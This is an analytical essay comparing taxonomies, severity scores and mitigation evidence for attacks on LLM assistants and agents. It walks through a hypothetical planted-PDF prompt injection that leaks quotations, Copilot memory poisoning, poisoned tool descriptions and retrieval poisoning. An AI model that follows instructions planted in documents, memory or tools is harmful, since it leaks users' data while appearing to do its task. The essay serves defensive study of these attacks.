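Suppose a stranger posing as a new supplier sends the company a price list as a PDF, and an employee files it in the document store. The PDF contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to send the company's current quotations to an outside address whenever someone asks for a price comparison. Nothing happens until the purchasing manager asks for a comparison three weeks later. The assistant then retrieves the file, emails the quotations to the stranger and gives the manager a correct answer.

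The case is invented, so the labels below come from applying each scheme's definitions to it. The last column shows where a company might send the problem if it knew only the label.

| Scheme | Likely label | Team that the label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Moia and colleagues | RAG poisoning (integrity, target: data) or user data exfiltration (confidentiality, target: LLM) | Document store or model |
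| Kim and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection by an external adversary, leading to a data leak | Whoever screens incoming content |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Memory and RAG poisoning, or prompt injection | Document store or model |
| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt injection, with excessive agency as a contributing fault | Model or application |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, or tool misuse | Any of the three |
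| NIST | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | Model or application |
| MITRE ATLAS | A sequence that includes entry, persistence and removal of data | Several teams, by step |

In such cases, Truong-Le and colleagues class an attack as memory and RAG poisoning if the poisoned store is indispensable, and as prompt injection if the store only delivers instructions. This rule doesn't settle this case. One coder could argue that the store was only a delivery channel, because the same paragraph would have worked in an email that the assistant read at once. Another could reply that the store was indispensable, because the attacker needed the file to stay there until someone asked about prices. Both readings are reasonable, which may help explain why the two coders didn't always choose the same class.

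These differences can affect which team responds to an attack and what it fixes. A team that receives a ticket marked "RAG poisoning" will probably delete the file and screen new uploads. If the ticket is marked "prompt injection", the model team may look for a better filter or ask the model's developer for a fix. A ticket marked "excessive agency" would go to the application team, which can stop the assistant from emailing unknown addresses. Deleting the file ends this attack but doesn't stop an attacker from planting another. Blocking unknown addresses prevents this kind of leak however the attacker words the instruction, though a planted file could still make the assistant report false prices.

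### Planting and activation

Truong-Le and colleagues stress that attackers often plant material and rely on a later event to activate it, as the three-week wait illustrates. In their collection, 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks (91%) activate when the system retrieves or recalls the poisoned content. All 19 backdoor attacks activate on a trigger, and 53 of the 70 attacks on tools take effect when the agent selects or calls a tool. By contrast, 52 of the 57 prompt-injection attacks activate as soon as the agent processes the attacker's content.

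Some of these figures follow from the definitions. An attack counts as a backdoor only if a trigger activates it, so the result of 19 out of 19 was guaranteed. So was the finding that all 18 multi-agent attacks spread between agents. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their figure for memory and retrieval has a similar weakness, since a poisoned store can hardly affect an agent that never reads from it.

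Activation on recall also does not imply a long delay, since an assistant might retrieve a poisoned file a minute after someone uploads it. The figures record which event triggers the attack but do not measure the delay.

Other results depend less on the definitions. Persistent control is an objective in only 15 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, so attackers who use persistent storage may often want only a one-off effect. An unauthorised action is an objective in 52 of the 70 attacks on tools.

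The delay can defeat a defence, as in an attack demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot and described by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) in *The Devil is in the Context*. The attack began with an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. The document's visible text instructed Copilot to finish the requested summary and then ask whether the information had been helpful. Either a positive or a negative reply caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations.

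A defence that restricts what untrusted documents can do might contain the attack in the first session, but once the instruction is in memory, the system may treat it as trusted guidance. The case also shows a problem with the scheme by Kim and colleagues, which assigns memory poisoning to an internal adversary with direct access to the agent's memory. Here an outsider needed only a document and a user's reply, so a company that dismissed memory poisoning as an insider's attack would underestimate it.

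### Whether a jailbreak violates integrity

Vassilev and colleagues make misuse a separate category, while Moia and colleagues count it under integrity because, they argue, a successful jailbreak breaks the model's safeguards and makes it behave differently from the way its developers intended. They concede that a jailbreak may leave the model's files unchanged, although a changed file would be the clearest sign of an integrity violation.

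The argument for a separate category is that the possible victims are outside the system. A user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon hasn't altered anyone's data or interfered with another user's task. Calling this an integrity violation stretches the term to cover any output the developer didn't want.

The decision greatly affects the totals. Moia and colleagues describe 20 of their 28 integrity threats as ways of jailbreaking the model's safeguards. If all 20 moved to a separate misuse category, it would be the largest, and integrity would shrink to eight threats. A careful reviewer would move fewer, because the 20 include prompt-to-SQL injection and infections that spread between agents, which can both damage a system even when its users are trying to use it properly.

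Inconsistent terminology also makes the comparison harder. Moia and colleagues' tables list "LLM misuse" as the attacker's goal for every integrity threat, including training data poisoning. The NIST taxonomy uses "misuse" only for attempts to get forbidden output.

For a company, the separate category seems more practical. Misuse requires rules about acceptable use and a way to deal with users who break them, but those measures don't help an employee whose assistant has followed instructions in a stranger's email.

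### Prompt injection as a family of attacks

Chang and colleagues object to treating prompt injection as one threat. They first argue that no one can classify an instruction without knowing the user's task and the system's rules. For example, a document might tell its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant should treat that sentence as content, but if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command.

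They therefore classify the injected instruction together with the task and the system. Their scheme has nine dimensions with two categories each. They include a dimension only if the others don't already capture it and it changes which defences work.

| Dimension | Categories | Why it matters to a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | Limits on untrusted text don't affect text that the system trusts |
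| Fragmentation | One payload or several | A filter that checks inputs separately may pass every fragment |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | A human reviewer may not see what the agent reads |
| Interpretability | Readable or in need of decoding | The model may understand an encoding that the filter doesn't |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | A test that doesn't meet the condition won't set off the attack |
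| Agent state | No lasting change or a lasting change | Removing the original text leaves the stored rule in place |
| Topic | Off-topic or on-topic | An on-topic instruction is harder to tell from legitimate content |
| Intended effect | Changes actions or only content | A check on tool names misses a false amount or recipient |
| Original task | Disrupted or preserved | A correct answer can conceal an unauthorised action |

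The planted price list contains a single, readable, conditional instruction. The instruction is on-topic and adds an unrequested email, but it preserves the manager's task and doesn't change the agent's memory or settings. The PDF's source label depends on company policy. The file came from a stranger, but a system that trusts everything in its document store would label it trusted. That policy could determine whether a defence based on source labels applies.

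Chang and colleagues also used the scheme to examine nine benchmarks, the standard sets of test attacks that researchers use to compare defences. Each pair of dimensions gives four combinations of categories, for a total of 144 across all pairs. The benchmarks left 19 of these (13%) untested, including 15 of the 36 combinations in which both categories need a more elaborate attack or a more capable system. A defence can therefore do well on thousands of test cases that nearly all resemble one another.

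They then rewrote 40 existing test cases to make them conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. Some of the new attacks succeeded against a model that had resisted all 40 originals. This supports their claim that the properties matter, but they changed all three at once, so the result can't show which of them made the difference.

Chang and colleagues count booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but they accept that topics could be divided differently in another application. They don't claim that their scheme's nine dimensions are enough, and they suggest adding the medium (text, image or sound) and the spread of attacks between agents.

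The single category is still worth keeping because most prompt injections exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. A model that reliably separated the two would weaken many of these attacks at once, but it wouldn't stop them all. In another case that Chang and colleagues describe, an attacker adds invisible instructions to a legitimate skill, which a user then installs in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Because a skill is supposed to give the agent instructions, even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could receive the attacker's command as a trusted instruction.

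## How the reviews rate severity and compare deployments

Moia and colleagues point out that no organisation has the resources to eliminate every threat, so they rate the severity of all 52 in their catalogue to help companies decide which to deal with first. They rate each threat with two methods that security teams already apply to ordinary software. Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives the threat a score from 0 to 10, and OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology gives it a label.

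For each threat, they imagined one way an attacker might carry it out, assumed a system that was vulnerable to it, and applied both methods. One threat was remote code execution, in which an attacker gets someone else's computer to run code the attacker chose. For example, an application might use a model to write a program that solves a user's maths problem, then run whatever the model returns. If the model reads a web page containing instructions to write a program that steals files, and follows them, the application will run that program too.

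### Remote code execution under CVSS

An analyst using CVSS chooses a value for each of eight metrics. The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the system, gives a numerical constant for most of these values. Moia and colleagues chose the following values for remote code execution.

| Metric | Value | Meaning | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work from anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
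| Attack complexity | High | Success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Required | Someone else must do something first | 0.62 |
| Scope | Changed | The damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | High for all three | The attacker gets full control | 0.56 each |

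The first four metrics describe how easy the attack is. Multiplying their constants together, with a scaling factor, gives the exploitability score:

$$E=8.22\times0.85\times0.44\times0.85\times0.62\approx1.62$$

The last three describe the damage. They combine into a sub-score in which each further loss adds less than the one before:

$$S=1-(1-0.56)^3\approx0.915$$

Because the scope has changed, the impact score is

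$$I=7.52\,(S-0.029)-3.25\,(S-0.02)^{15}\approx6.05$$

The base score is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Here the result is 8.28, which rounds up to 8.3. In CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and anything above that is critical.

Rating attack complexity as low instead of high would have changed the constant from 0.44 to 0.77 and raised the score to 9.6, changing the label to critical. For an LLM, this rating partly depends on how reliably the model follows planted instructions, and analysts could easily disagree about it. An analyst might rate complexity as high if the model follows the instructions in only one malicious email in twenty, but that low success rate matters little to an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

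The user interaction metric is also crude. In version 3.1, interaction counts as "required" both when a manager asks for a routine summary and when a manager clicks through a warning. Version 4.0 separates passive from active interaction, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. Moia and colleagues used 3.1 because it was still the most widely adopted version when they wrote.

### The same threat under OWASP

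OWASP's risk rating method has eight factors for likelihood and four for technical impact, each scored from 0 to 9. Moia and colleagues scored the likelihood of remote code execution as follows.

| Likelihood factor | Rating | OWASP's description |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 9 | Security penetration skills |
| Motive | 9 | High reward |
| Opportunity | 7 | Some access or resources required |
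| Size of the group | 9 | Anonymous internet users |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | Difficult |
| Ease of exploitation | 3 | Difficult |
| Awareness | 6 | Obvious |
| Intrusion detection | 8 | Logged without review |

The average is 6.75. All four impact ratings are 9, on the assumption that the attacker can read and corrupt all the data, stop every service and remain anonymous. OWASP classes an average below 3 as low, from 3 to below 6 as medium, and 6 or above as high. It then uses a matrix to combine the likelihood and impact levels into an overall severity.

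| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

Remote code execution is high on both, so its label is critical.

The skill rating measures how skilled the attackers are, so a more expert group makes an attack count as more likely. If the attackers in this example were complete beginners and nothing else changed, likelihood would fall to 5.75 and the label would drop to "high". That drop makes sense if only experts would succeed, but it makes less sense for a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum. OWASP acknowledges years of debate about this factor, recommends more mature methods, and says it won't accept edits to the skill ratings.

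### Where the two methods disagree

The OWASP and CVSS methods give the same severity label to 29 of the 52 threats. OWASP gives a more severe label to 17, and CVSS to six. OWASP labels six threats critical, while CVSS labels none critical. The six are remote code execution, token wasting, theft of API keys, exploitation of a model's software dependencies, multi-stage exploits and infections that spread between agents.

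| Threat | CVSS | OWASP likelihood | OWASP impact | Product | OWASP label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 8.3, high | 6.75 | 9.00 | 60.8 | Critical |
| Prompt-to-SQL injection | 8.5, high | 5.50 | 7.00 | 38.5 | High |
| Token wasting | 6.9, medium | 6.75 | 6.00 | 40.5 | Critical |
| Inhibiting the model's capabilities | 5.9, medium | 5.75 | 5.75 | 33.1 | Medium |
| User data exfiltration | 3.1, low | 6.50 | 3.75 | 24.4 | High |
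| Extraction of memorised data | 5.3, medium | 5.75 | 2.50 | 14.4 | Low |

Token wasting, in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill for a paid model, is rated medium under CVSS and critical under OWASP. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because both results are at the edge of a category. The CVSS score is a tenth of a point below high, and the OWASP impact average is exactly at the lower limit for high. If the attackers were "possibly traceable" rather than anonymous, the OWASP impact average would fall to 5.5 and the overall rating would fall to high.

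Moia and colleagues added the product column, multiplying likelihood by impact to see how the threats were spread out. OWASP takes its label from the matrix, so ranking threats by product can give a different order from ranking them by label. User data exfiltration has a product of 24.4 and a high label because its likelihood is high and its impact medium. Inhibiting the model's capabilities has a larger product, 33.1, but a medium label because both its averages are just below 6.

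Averaging the impact ratings causes a more serious problem, because it can make a complete data leak count as low impact. Moia and colleagues give the extraction of memorised training data the maximum confidentiality rating of 9, which means that all the data leaks. But its average impact is only 2.5, which counts as low, because integrity and availability are unaffected and the attacker is fully traceable. User data exfiltration has a lower confidentiality rating of 6 but a higher average impact, because the attacker is anonymous. A hospital or law firm would clearly need to change the weights before using this method.

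The CVSS rating for user data exfiltration, which is similar to the contract leak in the company assistant, has a weakness too. The score of 3.1 depends on a judgement that little confidential data is lost. If the loss is high, as it might well be for a supply contract, the score rises to 5.3.

Moia and colleagues give nine kinds of jailbreak the same CVSS values, which produce a score of 7.6. They rate the damage to integrity as high because an attacker can make the model behave as the attacker wants. The NIST taxonomy treats misuse separately from integrity. An analyst who took that view and recorded no integrity loss would score the jailbreaks 5.4, which would move all nine from high to medium severity.

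### Expert judgement behind the numbers

Neither method uses records of how often attacks happen. OWASP's likelihood factors are estimates of motive, skill and opportunity, and the CVSS base metrics describe how hard a vulnerability is to exploit once it exists. FIRST states in its user guide that CVSS measures severity and shouldn't be the only basis for assessing risk. OWASP also tells analysts to choose the worst-case attacker, and the CVSS base score assumes a reasonable worst case.

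There is good evidence that the CVSS formula reflects the opinions of the experts behind it. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compares CVSS scores with those from the closest scoring systems that fully conform to the CVSS maintainers' recorded views. The mean difference is 0.13 points and the largest is 0.40. These results don't show whether the experts were right about which vulnerabilities lead to harm. OWASP's method has the same limit, since OWASP advises companies to tune their ratings until they match those of a team of experts.

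Two organisations can apply the CVSS formula to the same flaw and get different scores. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares its own ratings with those of CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. For one vulnerability from 2017, the two differed on attack complexity, the privileges required and the loss of confidentiality. CERT/CC's choices give an exploitability score of 1.6, and NIST's give 3.9. These analysts could check facts about an actual product, whereas Moia and colleagues had to score imagined attacks on imagined systems.

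They describe their scores as interpretations for reference rather than exact measurements, but they don't expect other analysts' results to vary much. This seems optimistic, given how far a single choice can move a score.

They also leave out business impact, which differs from company to company. Token wasting, for example, might be critical for a small company with an unlimited account but trivial for one with a daily spending cap. OWASP considers business impact more important than technical impact. In its worked example, a vulnerability with medium likelihood and high technical impact would be rated high severity, but OWASP rates it low because the business impact is low.

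### Four deployments

The threats that matter also depend on how a system is built. Moia and colleagues describe each deployment with a string of nine fields. The first two give the stage (development or operation) and the use case. The other seven record design choices: where the training data came from, where the system runs, whether its software libraries are proprietary or open-source, whether users share a model, how prompts arrive, what outside resources the model can reach, and whether it learns from use. For example, the string for a chatbot on a user's device begins `ST:O/UC:CB/DP:U/DI:D`, which means a chatbot in operation, trained on public data and running on the device. The remaining fields record that it uses open-source libraries, is not shared between users, takes typed prompts, has no access to outside resources, and does not learn from use.

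The company assistant would have `UC:AG` for agent and `AR:H` for hybrid access to resources, because it uses both tools and a document store. An assistant that could search the mailbox but not send anything would have the same string. The notation therefore doesn't distinguish reading from acting, a difference that matters greatly when a malicious email arrives. It also has no field for memory kept between sessions, since "continuous learning" refers to improving the model with users' data.

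For each of four such deployments, Moia and colleagues list the risks under STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. Applied to the company assistant, they are:

- **Spoofing:** a stranger logs in as the purchasing manager.
- **Tampering:** someone alters the supply contract in the document store.
- **Repudiation:** an attacker can deny an action because there is no reliable log of it.
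- **Information disclosure:** the contract leaks.
- **Denial of service:** the assistant stops working or runs out of budget.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an attacker gains powers they were never given.

STRIDE prompts analysts to consider each kind of threat but doesn't rate them, so Moia and colleagues add CVSS scores adapted to each deployment.

| Deployment | Examples of risks and their CVSS scores |
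|---|---|
| Building a chatbot's model on company premises | Attacker poses as a software supplier (8.9), model leaks memorised data (6.5) |
| Chatbot on the user's device | User impersonation (5.0), side-channel leak (1.8) |
| Application with a model in the cloud and internet access | Remote code execution (7.1), user impersonation (6.4) |
| Agent split between the device and the cloud | Sound that hides a command for the speech recogniser (7.4), email that triggers remote code execution (7.1) |

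Supplier impersonation scores 8.9, higher than any threat in the main catalogue. The threat applies before the chatbot has any users, so a company that starts its security work at launch would miss it.

Remote code execution scores 7.1 in these deployments and 8.3 in the catalogue. Such changes are reasonable when circumstances differ, but one appears to be a mistake. Moia and colleagues write that token wasting scores higher on a device than in the catalogue because the privileges an attacker needs fall from high to none. But in their tables the score falls from 6.9 to 4.8, and the catalogue entry already lists the required privileges as none.

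The lists of related threats also need checking. The chatbot on a device has no tools or database, but its entry on user impersonation refers to a whole range of jailbreaks and injections, including prompt-to-SQL injection and infections between agents. According to the catalogue, neither threat affects chatbots.

### On the device or in the cloud

Running a model on the user's device improves privacy by keeping conversations off the provider's servers, but it also gives anyone who owns the device access to the model. An attacker can inspect the files, copy the model, remove its safeguards and query it without a rate limit. Malware on the device can steal chat histories and API keys. Side-channel attacks also become easier because the attacker can measure the hardware directly.

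A model in the cloud is harder to reverse-engineer than one on a device, but attackers can reach it from anywhere. They can try stolen passwords or exploit a badly configured server, and they may be able to intercept traffic. Employees of the cloud provider are also possible insider threats. If customers share infrastructure, one customer's data may leak to another. A hybrid system, with an app on the phone and a model on a server, has the problems of both.

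Moia and colleagues score user impersonation at 6.4 in the cloud and 5.0 on the device, and attribute the difference to the need for physical access to the device. But their description of the device risk also allows for malware, which can be installed remotely. The device entry also includes tampering with the model's weights, while the cloud entry includes denial of service. A lower score for the device is plausible, but the size of the difference means little because the two entries cover different threats.

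A cloud provider offers firewalls, access controls and monitoring that a customer can switch on quickly, although careless default settings may leave gaps. But the customer must trust staff whom it didn't hire and can't supervise, so Moia and colleagues consider the insider threat greater in the cloud than on the company's own servers. They note that CVSS can't represent this difference. A company that compared only the scores would overlook what may be its main reason for keeping sensitive data in-house.

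### Seven design dimensions

Kim and colleagues compare agents without scoring them. They think an agent's flexibility weakens its security, and they divide that flexibility into seven dimensions. They describe three levels for each dimension but treat it as a continuous range. Placing the company assistant on these scales takes some judgement.

| Dimension | Least flexible | Middle | Most flexible | Company assistant |
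|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data | Predefined sources | Any outside data | Most: anyone can email it |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Predefined sensitive data | Any sensitive data | Most: a mailbox can hold anything |
| Workflow | Simple chatbot | Fixed by the developer | Chosen by the model | Most |
| Action | Writes a response | Also retrieves | Also changes things | Most: it sends messages |
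| Memory | None | One session | Kept between sessions | Most |
| Tool | None | Known tools | Any tools | Middle, if the company approves each one |
| User interface | Text only | Image preview | Interactive web elements | Least |

This describes the assistant better than the nine-field string does, because it separates reading from acting and includes memory. It also helps identify specific changes. If the assistant forgot everything at the end of each session, an instruction in Monday's email could no longer take effect on Thursday. If the developer limited the application to a fixed workflow of comparing delivery dates and sending any change to the warehouse, a malicious email could still supply a false date but couldn't choose a new recipient. The manager could then no longer ask for anything else in the same request.

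The dimensions are separate in concept, but Kim and colleagues note that they can depend on one another in practice. For example, an interface that previews images may have to contact an outside server to show a picture, and an attacker can get private data written into the picture's web address. An assistant with no tool for sending messages could then leak data through its display.

The levels only give an order, so adding them up would be a mistake. The step from session memory to lasting memory may not be as dangerous as the step from known tools to any tools. Deployments at the same level can also differ in risk. An assistant that can message only the warehouse and one that can email anybody both count as changing things outside the system, although the second is far easier to abuse.

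### A healthcare assistant in detail

To decide where to put its defences, a company needs a more detailed picture of its own system. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), draw one for an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. They start from openCHA, an open-source framework for health agents, and map every route that data can take. Their diagram has five outside entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries, where data passes from one zone of trust to another. They treat any flow that crosses a boundary as suspect.

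They then apply STRIDE to each type of element, so the threats they consider depend on how they represent the model. If it were a data store, four of the six STRIDE categories would apply. They treat it as a process because it actively handles requests, which adds the other two categories, spoofing and elevation of privilege. For instance, an attacker might impersonate the component that sends the model its tasks, or exploit weak access controls to change the model's parameters.

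OpenCHA originally used a model through an outside company's API, but Nagaraja and Bahsi host a ready-made model themselves so that patient data stays inside the system. Had they kept the API, they would have drawn the model as an external entity, and the main threats would have been spoofing and repudiation. The shorter list wouldn't mean that the API version was safer, because the supplier would still have to deal with many of the other threats, and the hospital would face new ones, such as stolen API keys and a fake server posing as the model.

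Nagaraja and Bahsi find prompt injection both where the user's text enters the web application and inside the model. Security staff can filter the text as it enters, and data scientists can train the model to resist injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi observe that these teams often work separately, which makes it harder to plan the two measures together. Moia and colleagues' tables for four deployments assign defences to broad risks rather than to points in a data flow, so they don't show this division.

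To save space, the healthcare study publishes its analysis of only four of the 49 elements, one of each type. It gives no severity scores, so a hospital would have to decide what to fix first. It also leaves training data poisoning to contracts with the model's supplier, and it excludes the risk that doctors rely on wrong answers because it assumes the model's output is trustworthy. That is a large assumption for a medical assistant, and it fits poorly with the study's diagram, which treats data crossing the model's boundary as untrusted.

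Lists of threats, even scored ones, also don't show how one step leads to another. Security analysts can show this with an attack–defence tree, which divides the attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it and attaches possible mitigations to each step. For the malicious email that steals the supply contract, the tree would have one necessary step at each of the three layers, so reliably blocking any one step would stop this route. Analysts can attach CVSS scores to the steps, but multiplying those scores doesn't give the chance of a successful theft, because a score of 8.3 isn't a probability of 83%.

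## Which mitigations the reviews list and how many were tested

A company that knows which step of an attack it wants to block still has to choose among many mitigations. Moia and colleagues list 47 techniques, and Truong-Le and colleagues list 452 safeguards for agents alone. Being listed means only that somebody has proposed or recommended the measure. Reviewers may also map mitigations to the attacks they are relevant to, but a mitigation has been tested against an attack only if someone has tried it against that attack and reported the result.

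### The 47 techniques

Moia and colleagues divide their techniques into eight categories. The last column below shows the layer at which most of the techniques act.

| Category | Examples | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Cleaning training data, recording where it came from | Data |
| Development infrastructure | Trusted tools, integrity checks, monitoring | Service |
| Deployment infrastructure | Separate networks, software updates, rate limits | Service |
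| Model and application robustness | Adversarial training, unlearning, red teaming | Mostly model |
| Input preprocessing | Validating input, detecting malicious text | Model |
| Output processing | Checking or encoding what the model writes | Model or service |
| User's device | Protected hardware, antivirus software | Service |
| User awareness | Approval of privileged actions, training for staff | Service |

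Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so it learns to resist them. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

They also assign each technique to one or more of six phases: planning, system development, data engineering, model development, model integration and operation. A company can apply 34 of the 47 techniques during operation, and 19 of those only then. This helps a company that buys a ready-made model, because it can't clean the model's training data. Oddly, the incident response plan appears only under planning, although a company would carry it out during operation.

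The entries vary greatly in scope. Sanitising input and sanitising output count as two techniques, while "model general protection" counts as one even though it covers safe file formats, red teaming, training with human feedback and defensive prompts, and cites 34 works. A company that adopted 20 entries therefore wouldn't necessarily be better protected than one that adopted ten.

### Marks without measurements

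A second table in the catalogue matches the techniques to the eleven attack strategies. According to Moia and colleagues, a mark means that the technique either reduces the strategy's effects or completely mitigates them. The table gives no success rates or test conditions to distinguish the two, so a filter that lowers an attack's success rate from 90% to 85% would get the same mark as one that stops it entirely.

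The marks are therefore best read as signs of relevance. Training developers is marked for all eleven strategies, including side channels, while human approval of privileged actions is marked only for indirect prompts. Counting marks would make training look far more valuable than approval, even though approval is the one that could stop the company assistant from emailing a contract to a stranger.

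The mapping also differs between tables in the same review. When a malicious email to an agent leads to remote code execution, Moia and colleagues suggest isolating the environment where code runs, granting minimum permissions, and checking or formatting input in four ways. They leave out human approval, although their other table marks it as relevant to indirect prompts. A security team can use the tables as a checklist, but it will need other evidence to decide what to do first.

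### From 452 safeguards to 32 strong results

Truong-Le and colleagues go further by recording whether anyone tested a safeguard against a particular attack. They first sort their 452 safeguards by purpose. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the company assistant.

| Type | Purpose | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keep an attack out | 247 (54.6%) | Connect only approved tools |
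| Detective | Notice suspicious content or behaviour | 141 (31.2%) | Flag an instruction in an email |
| Containment | Limit the damage | 48 (10.6%) | Give the assistant access to one folder |
| Corrective | Remove or repair what the attacker changed | 14 (3.1%) | Delete a malicious note from memory |
| Recovery | Support the response to an incident | 2 (0.4%) | Revoke credentials, notify suppliers |

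They then link individual safeguards to individual attacks, but only where a source explicitly connects the two or tests them together. They don't assume that a safeguard against one prompt injection attack works against the others. This produces 660 links, of which 278 were directly assessed.

A safeguard is rated strong only if it directly addresses the attack's core mechanism and the attack rarely succeeds against it. A partial rating means the safeguard meaningfully reduces the attack's success but has important bypasses or relies on restrictive assumptions. A limited rating means the protection is weak, indirect, brittle or heavily dependent on assumptions.

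| Result | Links | Share of all 660 links | Share of the 278 assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Partial | 107 | 16.2% | 38.5% |
| Limited | 139 | 21.1% | 50.0% |
| Not evaluated | 382 | 57.9% | – |

The two percentages for strong protection answer different questions:

$$\frac{32}{278}\approx11.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{32}{660}\approx4.8\%$$

The first is the share of assessed links that earned a strong rating. The second is the share of all links for which researchers have tested the safeguard and found strong protection. It measures how much of the field's advice has strong evidence, so it falls whenever someone proposes a safeguard without testing it.

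Both figures are shares of links, and one safeguard can have several links, so neither figure is the share of safeguards that work. If researchers tested all 660 links, the share that proved strong could be anywhere from 4.8%, if none of the untested links did, to 62.7%, if all of them did. Applying the 11.5% to the untested links would assume that researchers chose what to test at random.

Papers that introduce an attack often test existing defences to show that the attack gets past them. *AgentPoison*, a 2024 paper by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, introduced an attack that poisons an agent's retrieval store and tested two defences against it. One filtered out text that a language model rates as improbable, and the other rephrased the query. Truong-Le and colleagues rate both as limited. Papers that introduce a defence have an incentive to show that it works. The totals include both kinds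 of test, and nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

### A poisoned tool description, from attack to rating

Truong-Le and colleagues illustrate the steps with a worked case from *When the Manual Lies*, a 2026 benchmark of attacks on MCP by Liu, Tang and colleagues. An attacker writes instructions into a tool's description. In the company assistant, for example, the description of a currency converter might say that the latest supply contract must be sent to a certain address before any conversion. The model reads the description while choosing a tool and may mistake the instruction for a genuine requirement and act without authorisation.

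A diagram in the review links attacks of this kind to two families of defence: validating tool descriptions and other metadata, and monitoring the agent while it runs. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that the diagram shows these defences are relevant but doesn't establish that either works.

The benchmark provides evidence on two safeguards. One is a filter based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The reviewers rate the filter's coverage as limited. This may be because a request to send a document somewhere looks harmless out of context, unlike a request for help with a crime.

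The other safeguard is reactive self-correction, which they rate as partial. It may reduce the consequences of an attack after the agent has acted, but it doesn't prevent the initial compromise. If the stranger already has the contract, recognising the mistake won't let the assistant undo the leak.

The partial rating needs checking. Truong-Le and colleagues write that the benchmark evaluates the filter and "proposes" self-correction. Under their rules, a safeguard that wasn't tested against the specific attack should be coded as not evaluated. Either the benchmark did test self-correction and their wording is imprecise, or the rating is too high.

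### Where defence research concentrates

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 274 papers and shows a similar shortage of measurement. Of the 92 papers that propose or evaluate a defence, only 18 report security, delay, running cost and the agent's usefulness together, and another 36 discuss costs only qualitatively or in theory. Companies need these measurements to know what they give up for better security, since an assistant that refuses every request would resist most attacks without being useful.

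The most common strategy, found in 49 of the 92 papers, is to have another language model check inputs or proposed actions. Limits on permissions appear in 30 papers and input filtering in 29, and a paper can count under more than one strategy. The categories are broad enough to include "red-team simulation", which accounts for 20 papers. One of these is AgentDojo, an environment for testing attacks and defences, which helps developers find weaknesses but doesn't block an attack on a deployed agent.

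Shahriar and colleagues also classify each paper by the main point at which its defence acts. In 72 papers it acts before the agent starts reasoning about the content, and in 20 it acts afterwards. This is consistent with the earlier count, in which prevention and detection make up 86% of safeguards. The two collections cite some of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent collections would be.

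Defence research is also uneven across attacks. Of the 81 defence papers with a primary attack category, 30 concern injection, 18 the manipulation of agents, 15 poisoning and extraction, and nine jailbreaks. Only three mainly concern attacks before execution, such as poisoned plugins and compromised supply chains. Truong-Le and colleagues place 51 of their 284 attacks under agent skills and supply chains. The categories don't match exactly, but researchers seem to have described far more ways to attack through third-party components than to defend against such attacks. Shahriar and colleagues note that their counts measure how much attention a defence receives, not how well it works.

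Even tested defences can be hard to compare. In one survey, the papers on threats use 124 benchmarks or datasets, 93 of which appear in only one paper. Definitions of a successful attack also vary. In WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, injected instructions diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but attackers achieved their final goal in at most 17%. The same defence could therefore look weak by the first measure and adequate by the second.

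### Gaps that the reviewers identify

Moia and colleagues conclude that no single technique will stop all attacks, or even all attacks of one class, and recommend defence in depth, which means using several mitigations together. They haven't determined how to assess the protection, cost or complexity of a combination, and they call for a method to do so.

This is a serious gap, because defences don't simply add up. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past two filters, *A* and *B*. The chance of that is

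$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

Suppose also that each filter misses 10% of attacks. If the filters fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the figure stays at 10% and the second filter adds nothing. Such overlap is a real possibility, as Shahriar and colleagues warn that a monitor built on the same family of models as the agent may share its vulnerabilities. An attacker who knows about both filters can also search for wording that gets past them both.

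Truong-Le and colleagues, too, recommend complementary controls. Their evidence supports the claim that no single safeguard protects against every class of attack, but it doesn't show which combination would, because each link they collected connects one safeguard to one attack.

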